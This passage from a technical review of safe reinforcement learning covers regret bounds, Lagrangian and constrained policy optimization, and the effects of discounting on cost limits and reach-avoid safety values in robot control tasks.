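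Huh and Yang first tried this with $\alpha=0.2$ on a moving point whose acceleration the agent controls. The method identified 44% of the truly safe states on average, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning. On a simulated two-jointed robot arm, it wrongly marked 4.1% of all states as safe, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary method and 5.2% for the Lyapunov method without the second policy. They acknowledge that approximation errors keep the theoretical guarantees from holding strictly. They also put a discount factor back into the updates to speed up learning, which gives every step a small chance of a harmless exit.

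### Proofs for episodes of fixed length

Regret bounds for safe learning came first for episodes of fixed length $H$. Some early algorithms limited only the total violation over all episodes, so a very safe episode could make up for an unsafe one. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) introduced an algorithm that meets the limit in every episode, with high probability, if the agent starts with a safe policy. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, lowered its regret bound to

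$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^{2.5}\,S\sqrt{AK}}{d-d_b}\Big).$$

In these bounds, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $d_b$ is the expected cost of the initial safe policy, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The bound is nine times as large when the initial safe policy uses 90% of the limit as when it uses 10%, because less of the limit is left for exploring. The algorithm of Mazumdar and colleagues also uses optimistic reward and pessimistic cost, but it constructs its own safe policy from the safe actions.

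To move towards larger problems, *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety* uses a linear model that describes states by $d_\phi$ numerical features. Its algorithm keeps every episode safe, and the main term of its regret bound grows as $\sqrt{d_\phi^3K}$ and does not depend on the number of states.

### Regret when an episode may never end

Most regret theory for episodes that end at a hitting time concerns stochastic shortest paths, which have no separate safety limit. Regret in this setting is the total cost the agent incurs over $K$ episodes, minus $K$ times the expected cost of the best proper policy. If an episode never ends, Cohen and colleagues define the regret as infinite, regardless of the cost incurred.

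This rules out the usual practice of keeping one policy for a whole episode. A policy based on poor estimates may be improper, and the agent would then follow it forever. The first algorithm of Cohen and colleagues therefore computes a new policy whenever the agent reaches a state where it has tried the chosen action too few times. Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Shortest Path*, instead give every action in the estimated model a small extra chance of reaching the goal, so that every policy terminates in that model, and reduce this chance as data accumulate.

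Their algorithm has a regret of order

$$B\sqrt{SAK},$$

up to logarithms and smaller terms. $S$ is the number of non-goal states, $A$ the number of actions, $K$ the number of episodes, and $B$ an upper bound on the best policy's expected total cost from any state, where a single step costs at most 1. No algorithm can do better in general, since Cohen and colleagues prove that on some problems every learner has an expected regret of at least $B\sqrt{SAK}/1024$. The first algorithm for this setting, by Tarbouriech and colleagues in 2019, had a bound that grew as $K^{2/3}$ when costs could be zero.

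The formula does not include the episode length. Yu and colleagues report that the corresponding lower bound for fixed-length episodes is of order $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$. The two agree once the step counter becomes part of the state, because there are then $SH$ states and the total cost can be as large as $H$, so $B\sqrt{SAK}$ becomes $H\sqrt{SHAK}=H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$. If a task's best policy takes 1,000 steps at a cost of 0.001 each, its expected total cost is only 1, and the shortest-path bound depends on that total rather than on the number of steps.

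Chen, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Finite-Horizon Approximation and Efficient Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path*, explain why such bounds are harder to prove. A discount shrinks the effect of an estimation error at every step, and a fixed horizon removes it after $H$ steps, but a random hitting time does neither. They compare the problem with a fixed-horizon one only in the proof, so neither the algorithm nor its policies need a step counter.

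*OPSRL-SSP* (Xu, Wei and Chen, November 2026) reached the same order with posterior sampling. Its algorithm draws several plausible sets of transition probabilities for each action and plans with the most favourable one. The bound is of order $B\sqrt{SAK}+BS^2A$. With 100 states and 4 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term alone falls to 10% of $B$ per episode after 40,000 episodes, but the sum of both terms takes about 550,000.

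The one-step risk fits this theory poorly because it is zero for most actions. The strongest results, which hardly depend on the best policy's expected time to the goal, require positive costs or extra knowledge. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm can achieve such results for general costs.

One way around the problem is to measure regret in probabilities. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) maximise the probability of reaching the goal before the forbidden set. Each episode then adds at most 1 to the regret, even if the policy would never finish. Their algorithm stops each episode at a deadline and resets the agent, and they prove that the number of episodes that miss the deadline grows more slowly than $K$. The regret grows as $\sqrt K$,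 even if no policy is certain to reach the goal. But the algorithm does not limit how often the agent enters the forbidden set while it learns.

### Constrained problems in 2025 and 2026

*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) assumes a known model, as Omidi and colleagues do. In its example, a commuter wants to reach work as fast as possible with limits on average price and effort, and the only optimal policy is to run half the time and take a taxi the other half.

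Two papers present methods that learn from experience. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) uses a simulator to estimate the probability that a given policy reaches its target before an unsafe set. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also improves the policy, minimising cost under a limit on a similar probability. It proves convergence to a locally optimal policy, but this guarantee applies to the end of training, not to each policy along the way.

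None of these provides a regret bound for Mazumdar and colleagues' problem, in which the limit holds in every episode and the episode ends at a hitting time. Combining the two lines of work is difficult because shortest-path algorithms may change policy mid-episode, while the proof of p-safety assumes one policy throughout. In the five-state example, a policy that takes action 2 in states 1 and 3 and action 1 in state 2 has a risk of 0.08. The earlier policy, which takes action 1 in states 1 and 3 and action 2 in state 2, has a risk of 0.224. Both meet the limit of 0.5, but an agent that follows the first policy for one step and then switches to the second has a risk of 0.736.

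## What happens when deep reinforcement learning trains on one sum and is judged on another?

The algorithms in the previous section mostly work with tables of states. Deep reinforcement learning handles larger problems by using neural networks for the policy and the value estimates, and most of its safe algorithms train those networks on discounted costs. But most benchmarks, including Safety Gymnasium, compare the undiscounted cost of a finite episode with a limit, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out. Deep algorithms nevertheless estimate the effect of a policy change as if the process ran forever and costs were discounted.

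### One update of a Lagrangian method

A Lagrangian method penalizes cost with a weight $\lambda$, as in the known-model case, but finds the right weight by trial. OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes a version built on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small.

The agent first collects a batch of experience with its current policy. The program takes the average logged cost per episode, $J_C$, and compares it with the limit $d$. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the rule for the new price:

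$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d),\,0\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier update uses the undiscounted sum of costs. If the average episode cost is 50, the limit is 25 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.25.

Next comes the policy step. Let $Q(x,a)$ be the expected total after taking action $a$ in state $x$. The advantage $A(x,a)=Q(x,a)-V(x)$ measures how much larger this total is than the policy's average from the same state. The program estimates one advantage for reward, $A_R$, and one for cost, $A_C$, and makes actions more likely if they have a high value of

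$$\frac{A_R(x,a)-\lambda A_C(x,a)}{1+\lambda}.$$

The discounted sums enter here, in both advantages. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for another library, Safe Policy Optimization, gives the same two steps and lists $\gamma=0.99$ among its settings.

The penalty weight keeps rising as long as the measured cost exceeds the limit, so training still pushes the undiscounted cost toward the limit. But discounting can make the agent meet the limit in a poor way. Each advantage discounts future costs from the moment of the action, so a late cost counts almost fully toward the action just before it but only a little toward an action taken much earlier.

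Suppose a robot can take two shortcuts in each episode, and the limit on total cost is 1. The first shortcut gains 2 units of reward and causes a cost of 1 immediately. The second gains 0.5 and causes a cost of 1 after 300 steps, which discounting reduces to 0.049. The robot starts by taking both, which exceeds the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier rises. When the multiplier reaches 2, the robot gives up the first shortcut because it is no longer worthwhile, but it keeps taking the second, which remains worthwhile up to a multiplier of 10.2. Total cost falls to 1 and the multiplier stops rising, leaving the robot with a reward of 0.5 instead of the 2 it could have earned by taking only the first shortcut.

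In the five-state example, this mixture of sums does almost no harm. With $\gamma=0.9$ in the policy step, the two actions in state 1 become equally good at a multiplier of 3.48 instead of 3.44. The choices in states 2 and 3 stay the same, so the policy that brings the measured risk to 0.5 is still the best.

### The gradient when the policy decides the end

To train on the undiscounted sum, the policy step needs the gradient of that sum. If the episode ends at a hitting time, a change to the policy also changes how many terms the sum has, and one might expect the gradient to need an extra term for this. Ribera Borrell and colleagues prove that it does not. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a network, and an expected total $J$ of either reward or cost,

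$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t)\,Q(x_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This is the same as the formula for a fixed length, except that $\tau$ is random. $Q$ already includes the action's effect on the episode's length, because it counts everything from the present action until the episode ends. The proof requires that every episode end with probability 1.

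The same gradient also has a form that averages over states. Let $\rho(x)$ be the share of all steps that the process spends in state $x$, which is the expected number of visits to $x$ divided by the expected length. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}[\tau]\;\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,Q(x,a)\big].$$

(Ribera Borrell and colleagues count the terminal state as a further step, so their factor is larger by 1.)

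A program that averages over the pooled steps of many episodes computes only the second factor. In the five-state example, let $\theta$ be the probability of action 1 in state 1, with the other choices as in the best policy. The risk is 0.224 after action 1 and 0.736 after action 2, so the gradient of the risk is $0.224-0.736=-0.512$. At the best policy's $\theta=0.461$, an episode lasts 2.09 steps on average. The pooled average is therefore $-0.512/2.09=-0.245$, which has the same sign as the true gradient but less than half its size.

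People often justify leaving out the expected episode length by saying that the learning rate can absorb it. Ribera Borrell and colleagues reply that the expected length changes during training, so leaving it out unintentionally changes the effective learning rate. They tested this on a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, with episodes that end only at the top. During training, the average episode shrank from about 10,000 steps to about 100. The best learning rate was 0.0001 with the correct formula and 0.05 with the expected length left out. Without the expected length, the effective rate was therefore a twentieth of the correct formula's at the start of training and five times the correct formula's at the end.

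The correct formulas performed significantly better on this task, and runs without the factor eventually stopped because their trajectories no longer fit in memory. The correct formulas also converged faster on a task where a robot arm has to bring its fingertip to a target, and about twice as fast on a 20-dimensional problem from molecular dynamics.

These experiments used plain gradient steps, with a separately tuned learning rate for each formula. Many deep reinforcement learning programs instead use the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. This cancels much of any slowly changing factor in the gradient, so the benefit may be smaller with Adam. Ribera Borrell and colleagues leave the combination with PPO to future work.

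In a Lagrangian method, the missing factor doesn't affect the balance between reward and cost, because it would multiply both gradients equally. It matters more in methods that predict the next policy's cost and compare the prediction with the limit.

### Predicting the cost of the next policy

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and co-authors introduced in 2017, is the best-known method of that kind. Before each update, it looks for the small change to the policy that raises reward the most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. To predict the cost of a new policy $\pi'$ from data collected with the current policy $\pi$, it uses

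$$\hat J_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_\gamma,\;a\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi'(a\mid x)}{\pi(a\mid x)}\,A_C(x,a)\Big].$$

Here $d_\gamma(x)$ is the share of discounted time the process spends in $x$ under the current policy. The ratio of probabilities converts an average over the current policy's actions into one over the new policy's. Dai and colleagues call this advantage-based estimation and note that it requires $\gamma\neq1$, because the fraction's denominator is zero when $\gamma=1$.

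Discounting can be treated as a probability $1-\gamma$ of ending the episode at each step. If the episode can end no other way, its average length is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which has the same role in the gradient as $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$. If every episode of a task ends on its own, one can therefore set $\gamma=1$, replace $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, weight each state by the ordinary share of steps spent in it, and use undiscounted advantages. If episodes have a fixed length, the advantages must also depend on the remaining time.

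With $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction is 100, however long the episode lasts. Suppose a robot's cost is 20 per 1,000-step episode, the limit is 25, and an update would add 0.01 to the cost of every step. The formula predicts a cost of $20+100\times0.01=21$, so the update looks safe, but the true cost is $20+1{,}000\times0.01=30$, which is above the limit.

The formula also uses the old policy's state visits in place of the new policy's. The earlier policy with a risk of 0.224 takes action 1 in state 3 and visits that state 0.28 times on average. Switching to action 2 in every state has a cost advantage of 0.512 in state 1 and $-0.8$ in state 3. Even without a discount, the predicted risk is $0.224+0.512-0.28\times0.8=0.512$. The new policy's true risk is 0, because it never takes the risky action in state 3. The prediction is too high because it assumes 0.28 visits to state 3, while the new policy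 averages 0.92.

For small updates this second error becomes negligible, because it shrinks faster than the change in cost. The error from the discount shrinks only in proportion to the change, so smaller steps do not remove it. It can even give the predicted change the wrong sign. If an update removes a cost of 1 at step 10 and adds a cost of 2 at step 100, the total rises by 1, but the discounted total falls by 0.17.

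Dai and colleagues looked for such errors in a deliberately simple task. An agent moves along a line by up to 0.2 per step and incurs a cost that depends on its position, and the costs over 100 steps may total at most 8. They made updates of a fixed small size and measured the relative error, which is the error in the predicted change divided by the true change. Predicting no change would give a relative error of 1. The advantage-based estimates had errors above 1, so predicting no change would have been more accurate at those points.

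### Differentiating through the simulator

Their alternative, gradient-based estimation, predicts the cost after a small parameter change $\delta$ from the slope of the undiscounted cost:

$$\hat J_C(\theta+\delta)=J_C(\theta)+\delta^{\top}\nabla_\theta J_C(\theta).$$

The error is at most proportional to the square of the size of $\delta$. To find the slope, the program differentiates each simulation step and follows the effect of a parameter change through all later states. This requires a simulator in which the next state is a differentiable function of the current state and action.

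Their algorithm, constrained gradient-based policy optimization (CGPO), uses the estimate inside a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current parameters. If the estimated cost is within the limit throughout the neighbourhood, the algorithm raises reward. If the estimated cost exceeds the limit throughout, it lowers cost as fast as it can. Otherwise it maximises the predicted reward over the part that satisfies the limit. The algorithm shrinks the neighbourhood when recent predictions have been poor or the cost is close to the limit.

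The trajectory formula of Ribera Borrell and colleagues could also give the slope, without a differentiable simulator. Dai and colleagues tried a formula of this type on the simple task. With 100 steps and their smallest updates, its average relative error was about 36, compared with 0.001 for differentiation through the simulator. The more likely cause of the large error is noise, which they report. They suggest that the sampled formula misses how the policy changes the states it visits, but that formula is exact on average.

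Differentiating through the simulator can give the wrong gradient when an episode ends at a hitting time. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 per step until it has moved 10 metres, and the policy parameter is its speed. A faster robot takes fewer steps, so its total cost is lower. But the derivative of each step's cost is zero, so the computed gradient is also zero and training doesn't increase the speed. Ribera Borrell and colleagues warn that one cannot simply differentiate the total this way if the policy affects when the episode ends.

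Dai and colleagues' tasks last a fixed 200 or 300 steps, so this problem did not arise. They added limits on position or speed to four simulated control tasks and compared CGPO with six other algorithms. The table gives the share of updates in safety-critical areas that violated the limit, and the number of simulated steps needed to reach a good policy that stays within the limit.

| Task | Violations, CGPO | Violations, best other | Steps, CGPO (millions) | Steps, best other (millions) |
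|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4.0% | 6.0% | 1.77 | 2.32 |
| Reacher | 14.3% | 30.7% | 1.15 | 1.98 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.3% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 2.32 |
| Ant | 6.4% | 9.5% | 8.52 | 9.29 |

CGPO was best on both measures in every task, but the comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from removing the discount. CPO, which also predicts the next policy's cost, had violation rates of 6.0%, 30.7% and 24.6% on the three tasks where it produced a figure. Unlike CGPO, it uses a discount and learns from samples. Two other algorithms differentiate through the simulator and enforce the limit with a penalty on cost. Their violation rates were between 24% and 68%, so a differentiable simulator alone does not explain CGPO's results.

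Prediction errors were larger on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, than on the simple task. Dai and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's less differentiable motion. Where a simulator is not differentiable, they suggest training a neural network to imitate it and differentiating the network instead. This worked on two other tasks but took more time and computation.

### An early test with no discount on cost

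Setting $\gamma=1$ in an existing algorithm can make it fail. In *SaFormer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on agents that learn only from recorded data. The cost at each step was the total torque on the robot's joints, and the limit was meant to protect its motors. Torque wears out a motor as much in the last step as in the first, so they consider the undiscounted sum more practical.

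They compared their method with two others that learn cost values through a Bellman equation. BCQ-L adds a penalty on cost to a standard algorithm for learning from recorded data, while CPQ penalises unsafe actions in the value estimates. The table shows the undiscounted costs on three HalfCheetah datasets, with the last column for an agent trained without a cost limit.

| Data | Limit | SaFormer | BCQ-L | CPQ | No limit |
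|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4,490 | 4,487 | 4,530 | 4,548 | 4,532 |
| Medium-replay | 4,300 | 4,290 | 4,444 | 4,408 | 4,449 |
| Medium-expert | 4,300 | 4,297 | 4,469 | 4,370 | 4,479 |

The two older methods often did little better than an agent with no cost limit, though their violations look small as percentages. On the medium-replay data, the unconstrained cost had to fall by 149 to meet the limit, and CPQ reduced it by 41.

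The discount was only part of the problem for BCQ-L and CPQ. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a limit of 400, BCQ-L still exceeded the limit on all three datasets. CPQ clearly exceeded it on medium-replay, though it achieved 73% of the required reduction there, compared with 27% without a discount.

Zhang and colleagues blame an inherent weakness of Q-learning. The task probably contributes too, because HalfCheetah has no terminal state and only the time limit ends an episode. If the value estimate does not account for the remaining time, the undiscounted Bellman equation cannot be satisfied, because the value would have to equal itself plus a positive cost, on average.

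SaFormer avoids the Bellman equation. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to propose actions based on the recent history and how much more cost the agent may incur. A second network predicts the remaining cost of each proposed action. This network learns directly from the remaining costs in the recorded runs, so it needs no discount to keep its estimates stable. The agent discards actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining limit, then takes the one with the highest expected reward.

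The same trained network can follow different cost limits, and on HalfCheetah it met 11 of the 12 that Zhang and colleagues tried. It failed at the strictest limit for the medium-replay data, with a cost of 4,203 against a limit of 3,928. That dataset contains only 202 runs, and about nine tenths of them exceed the limit, so the network had few examples within the limit to learn from.

### Runs too short to contain an episode

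Recorded runs at least contain complete episodes. Training in fast simulators on graphics processors often doesn't complete an episode between updates, because it runs thousands of copies of a task at once and updates the policy after only a few steps of each. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) examines how this affects a limit on the cost of an episode.

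In the main experiments, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the policy changes every 10 steps. If all copies of the environment start together, the program gets a new episode cost once every 100 updates, or five times in a training run of 500 updates. Each of these costs combines 10 steps from each of 100 successive policies. Between measurements, the usual program reuses the last one.

Lim and Yoo solve most of this with staggered resets, which they take from earlier work on ordinary reinforcement learning. They divide the copies into 100 groups and start each group at a different stage of the episode. At every update, one group is at steps 0 to 9, another at steps 10 to 19, and so on. With $M$ groups that each run for $K$ steps, the estimated episode cost is

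$$\hat J_C=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\;\text{average over group } m \text{ of }\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}c(x_{mK+k},a_{mK+k}).$$

All the actions in this sum come from the current policy. Some bias remains because older policies led to the state where each group of 10 steps begins. For example, a group may start in a crowded corner because an older policy took the robot there, although the current policy would have avoided it.

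They therefore require the estimate to stay below the limit by a margin. Part of the margin allows for random error and shrinks as the number of copies grows. The rest comes from a network that learns how the current policy's starting states would differ from the collected ones. The table shows results with CPO on two navigation tasks, one with a simple point robot and one with a car, under a cost limit of 25.

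| Resets | Copies | Point: cost | Point: reward | Car: cost | Car: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 2,000 | 55.5 | 15.1 | 65.9 | 29.1 |
| Staggered | 2,000 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 28.6 | 25.1 |
| Staggered, with margin | 2,000 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Staggered | 8,000 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 26.5 | 32.2 |
| Staggered, with margin | 8,000 | 21.2 | 18.8 | 21.1 | 29.6 |

Staggering the resets removed most of the violation, and the margin removed the rest. The margin reduced the point robot's reward by about half with 2,000 copies, but by only about a tenth with 8,000. Nearly all of the margin's effect came from the allowance for random error. The learned correction alone left the point robot's cost at 27.0 with 8,000 copies.

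With 8,000 copies, training reached rewards comparable to those of the usual method in much less time, although it needed more simulated steps.

Lim and Yoo also tried averaging a network's predictions of future cost instead of adding up the observed costs. With this version, the cost exceeded the limit in three of six configurations despite the margin, which does not cover the network's errors. The predictions are discounted, so the limit has to be converted to their scale. The version that adds up observed costs measures the plain sum, but both versions keep $\gamma=0.99$ in the policy step, so the mismatch from the start of this section remains.

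The compiled program runs fastest when every group keeps the same size, so if a copy reaches a terminal state early, the program freezes it there until its whole group resets. This wastes some computation, but it has the same effect as the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{t<\tau\}$ in the formula for the safety function, as long as a frozen copy adds no cost and still counts in the group's average.

With a hitting time, older policies also influence how many copies are still running. Suppose only 20% of episodes reached step 500 under recent policies, while 80% would under the current one. Then only 20% of the copies in the group covering steps 500 to 509 are still running. If those copies are otherwise typical, the estimate counts only a quarter of the current policy's cost at that stage. An agent that has just learned to stay in the episode longer would look safer than it is until new runs replace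 the old ones. The learned correction is meant to handle such differences, but the navigation tasks do not test whether it does, because reaching a goal there produces a new goal instead of ending the episode.

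## Can a discount be put back for the sake of stable learning?

A discount makes each Bellman update a contraction, and without one a network may converge to a false solution of the Bellman equation. Many methods that aim to limit the probability of harm therefore still use a discount, but they apply it to different quantities.

Discounting underestimates both a policy's harm and its probability of success. Underestimating harm makes the policy look safer than it is. But if the limit requires success with probability at least $1-p$, a policy that meets it with the discounted value also meets it without the discount.

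### Discounting success

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, discount success in order to train a backup policy. This policy returns a robot to a small "base set" of states in which a simple controller provably keeps it safe. The base set serves as the goal set $E$, and everything outside the safe region is the forbidden set $U$. With a discount factor $\beta$ below 1, the safe-arrival value is

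$$V_\beta(x)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\beta^{\tau_E}\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau_E<\tau_U\}\big].$$

The discounted value is 1 in the base set and 0 in the forbidden set. In every other state, it equals $\beta$ times the expected value of the next state, so the update is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. If we interpret the discount as a probability $1-\beta$ of exiting at each step, the value is the probability of reaching the base set before exiting or entering the forbidden set.

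In the wait-or-go problem, the discount helps by leaving only one solution to the equation for the highest probability of success. The equation was $R=\max(R,\,0.9)$, which every number from 0.9 to 1 solves. With the discount it becomes $R=\max(\beta R,\,0.9\beta)$, and the only solution is $0.9\beta$.

If nothing is random, a policy that arrives safely after $N$ steps has value $\beta^N$, and a policy that fails has value 0. A positive value therefore means that safe arrival is certain, so the discount does not obscure whether a policy is safe. The fastest safe policy has the highest value.

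With random outcomes, a positive value means only that the policy has some chance of success. Its size depends on both the probability and the speed of success. The earlier five-state policy reaches the goal with probability 0.776, but with $\beta=0.9$ its safe-arrival value is 0.626. The discount can also rank a less reliable route above a more reliable one. With $\beta=0.99$, a route that succeeds with probability 0.8 after 10 steps has a value of 0.72, while one that succeeds with probability 0.99 after 100 steps has a value of 0.36.

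Yun and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming known, deterministic dynamics. Their safety proof also doesn't depend on the learned value. At each step, the last layer of the task policy simulates the backup policy and replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that still lets the robot return safely to the base set. A poor backup policy restricts the robot more but does not make it unsafe, provided the robot starts in a state from which the backup policy works.

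The method was tested on two tasks where the path to follow leaves the safe region. A wheeled vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre while following a path that swings out to 2.5 metres, and a drone had to stay below a ceiling while following a vertical loop that crosses it. With this method, all 10,000 test episodes of each task were safe. CPO, which limits an expected cost, was safe in 64% of episodes on the first task and 70% on the second.

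For the drone, the trained backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. This reduced the position error from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. When Yun and colleagues removed the last layer after training, no episode was safe.

### Certificates for random outcomes

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* deals with tasks in which the agent must succeed with probability at least $p$ at the lowest cost. The paper defines a reach-avoid probability certificate as a function that never exceeds the true probability of success. The safe-arrival value qualifies, because $\beta^{\tau_E}$ is at most 1, but it gives the learner no signal until a run reaches the target. The paper therefore proposes a second certificate, based on the equation

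$$V(x)=\max\big\{h(x),\;\min\{g(x),\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\}\big\}.$$

Here $h$ is $M$ in the forbidden set and $-M$ elsewhere, and $g$ is $-M$ in the target set and positive elsewhere. This fixes $V$ at $M$ after harm and at $-M$ after success. Before either happens, $V$ is a discounted average that cannot exceed $g$, and the designer can vary $g$ across states to give the learner more guidance. The update contracts by a factor of $\gamma$. Wherever $V$ is negative, the probability of success is at least $-V/M$.

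This bound is never tighter than the safe-arrival value with the same discount, because harm now counts against success instead of counting as zero. In the five-state example, with $\gamma=0.9$, $M=1$ and $g=1$ in the non-terminal states, the bound is 0.456, the safe-arrival value is 0.626 and the true probability is 0.776. Requiring the new bound to be at least 0.5 would therefore reject this policy.

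In long tasks, $\gamma^{\tau_E}$ makes both bounds very small. To correct for this, the training algorithm divides by a compensation factor, the average of $\gamma^{\tau_E}$ over successful runs. In the example, the factor is 0.806. Dividing the safe-arrival value by it gives exactly 0.776, and dividing the new bound by it gives 0.565.

The paper warns that the corrected number is not a certified bound on the probability of success. It would be one if the values were exact, because $-V/M$ never exceeds the safe-arrival value, which is the compensation factor times that probability. But the algorithm has to learn the factor from successful runs, and if its estimate is too low, the corrected number can exceed the true probability. The experiments used this corrected version, so the certificate does not cover the policies they produced.

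The table shows how often the agent reached the target with each of the two forms when $p$ was 0.5. Both forms had the correction and the same amount of training.

| Task | Noise in the actions | Safe-arrival form | New form |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | None | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| FixedWing | None | 47.1% | 87.6% |
| Safety Hopper | 10% | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| Safety HalfCheetah | 10% | 43.9% | 79.9% |

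The looser bound worked much better than the safe-arrival form, which fell short of the required 50% on every task. The paper attributes the difference to the safe-arrival form's sparse signal. With the same training, an earlier reach-avoid method designed for deterministic tasks reached the target in 62% of runs on PointGoal and 74% on FixedWing.

The success rates with the new form are far above the threshold, so $p$ seems to act more like a tuning parameter than a limit. On Safety Hopper, the agent hardly moved when $p$ was 0. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates and moderate cost, while values of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply and the success rate only slightly.

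### The worst moment of a run

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, does not add up costs at all. It gives each state a margin $m(x)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside the forbidden set. The value of a run is its smallest margin, and the value of a state is the best that any policy can achieve from there:

$$V(x)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge0}m(x_t),\qquad V(x)=\min\big\{m(x),\;\max_a V(x')\big\}.$$

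If $V(x)$ is nonnegative, some policy can avoid harm forever. The value stays finite however long the run lasts, because a hundred steps near an obstacle lower it no more than one does.

The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used the traditional grid-based solution on systems with at most six state dimensions, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Learning from samples has worked on systems with as many as 112 dimensions. But the equation on the right is not a contraction. For a robot permanently parked two metres from the nearest wall, it becomes $V=\min(2,V)$. Every number up to 2 is a solution, including negative numbers, which would mean that a collision is certain.

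The survey describes two ways to add a discount, here with signs changed so that a negative value means harm. The first comes from a 2018 paper by Akametalu and co-authors, and the second from a 2019 paper by Fisac and co-authors:

$$V=\min\big\{m,\;\gamma\max_a V(x')\big\},\qquad V=(1-\gamma)\,m+\gamma\min\big\{m,\;\max_a V(x')\big\}.$$

The first discounts the margins themselves. The second is the average worst margin over a run that stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The table compares them for a robot whose margin is 2 until it collides and $-1$ afterwards, with $\gamma=0.99$.

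| Situation | No discount | Discounted margins | Random end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain collision in 10 steps | −1 | −0.90 | −0.71 |
| Certain collision in 41 steps | −1 | −0.66 | 0.01 |
| Certain collision in 1,000 steps | −1 | −0.00004 | 2.00 |
| Parked safely forever | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With discounted margins, the sign is right in every row, but all safe states have a value of exactly 0, so a learned estimate would have to distinguish 0 from $-0.00004$. With the random end, the value still shows how far a safe robot is from the wall, but a robot that is certain to collide in 41 steps looks safe.

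El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, study the form with discounted margins for deterministic systems in continuous time. They prove that its update is a contraction whose only fixed point is the value from control theory, so the sign of that value still shows which states can reach a given set.

### Moving the discount toward 1

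The random-end form approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the collision example, the shortest warning time at which the sign is wrong grows from 41 steps to 406 with $\gamma=0.999$, and to 4,055 with $\gamma=0.9999$. But a higher $\gamma$ also makes the guaranteed reduction in error at each update smaller, so designers often start with a lower $\gamma$ and raise it during training.

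Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, separate accuracy from stability. Their method evaluates a given policy by taking the worst margin over a recorded stretch of random length $n$, with an average length of $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps. It then includes the network's estimate for the state at the end of the stretch with probability $\delta^n$, and otherwise ignores what comes later. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most

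$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^n]=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\delta}{1-\lambda\delta}.$$

With $\lambda=0.99$ and $\delta=0.95$, this factor is 0.16, compared with 0.99 for an ordinary discount of $\gamma=0.99$. Late harm still counts for less, so a collision that is certain to happen 100 steps ahead has a weight of 0.45. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.999 increases the weight to 0.92 and lowers the factor to 0.02, so both accuracy and stability improve. However, this requires longer recordings, because the average stretch grows from 100 steps to 1,000.

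Chen and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom that had to keep its balance and avoid obstacles. The method identified safe states and estimated margins more accurately than a one-step method that used the random-end form and raised $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99.

A finite horizon also makes the discount unnecessary. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gradually extends the time horizon up to a fixed bound, so the undiscounted values stay finite. It keeps an optional discount because discounting gives a denser learning signal and encourages the system to reach its goal sooner.

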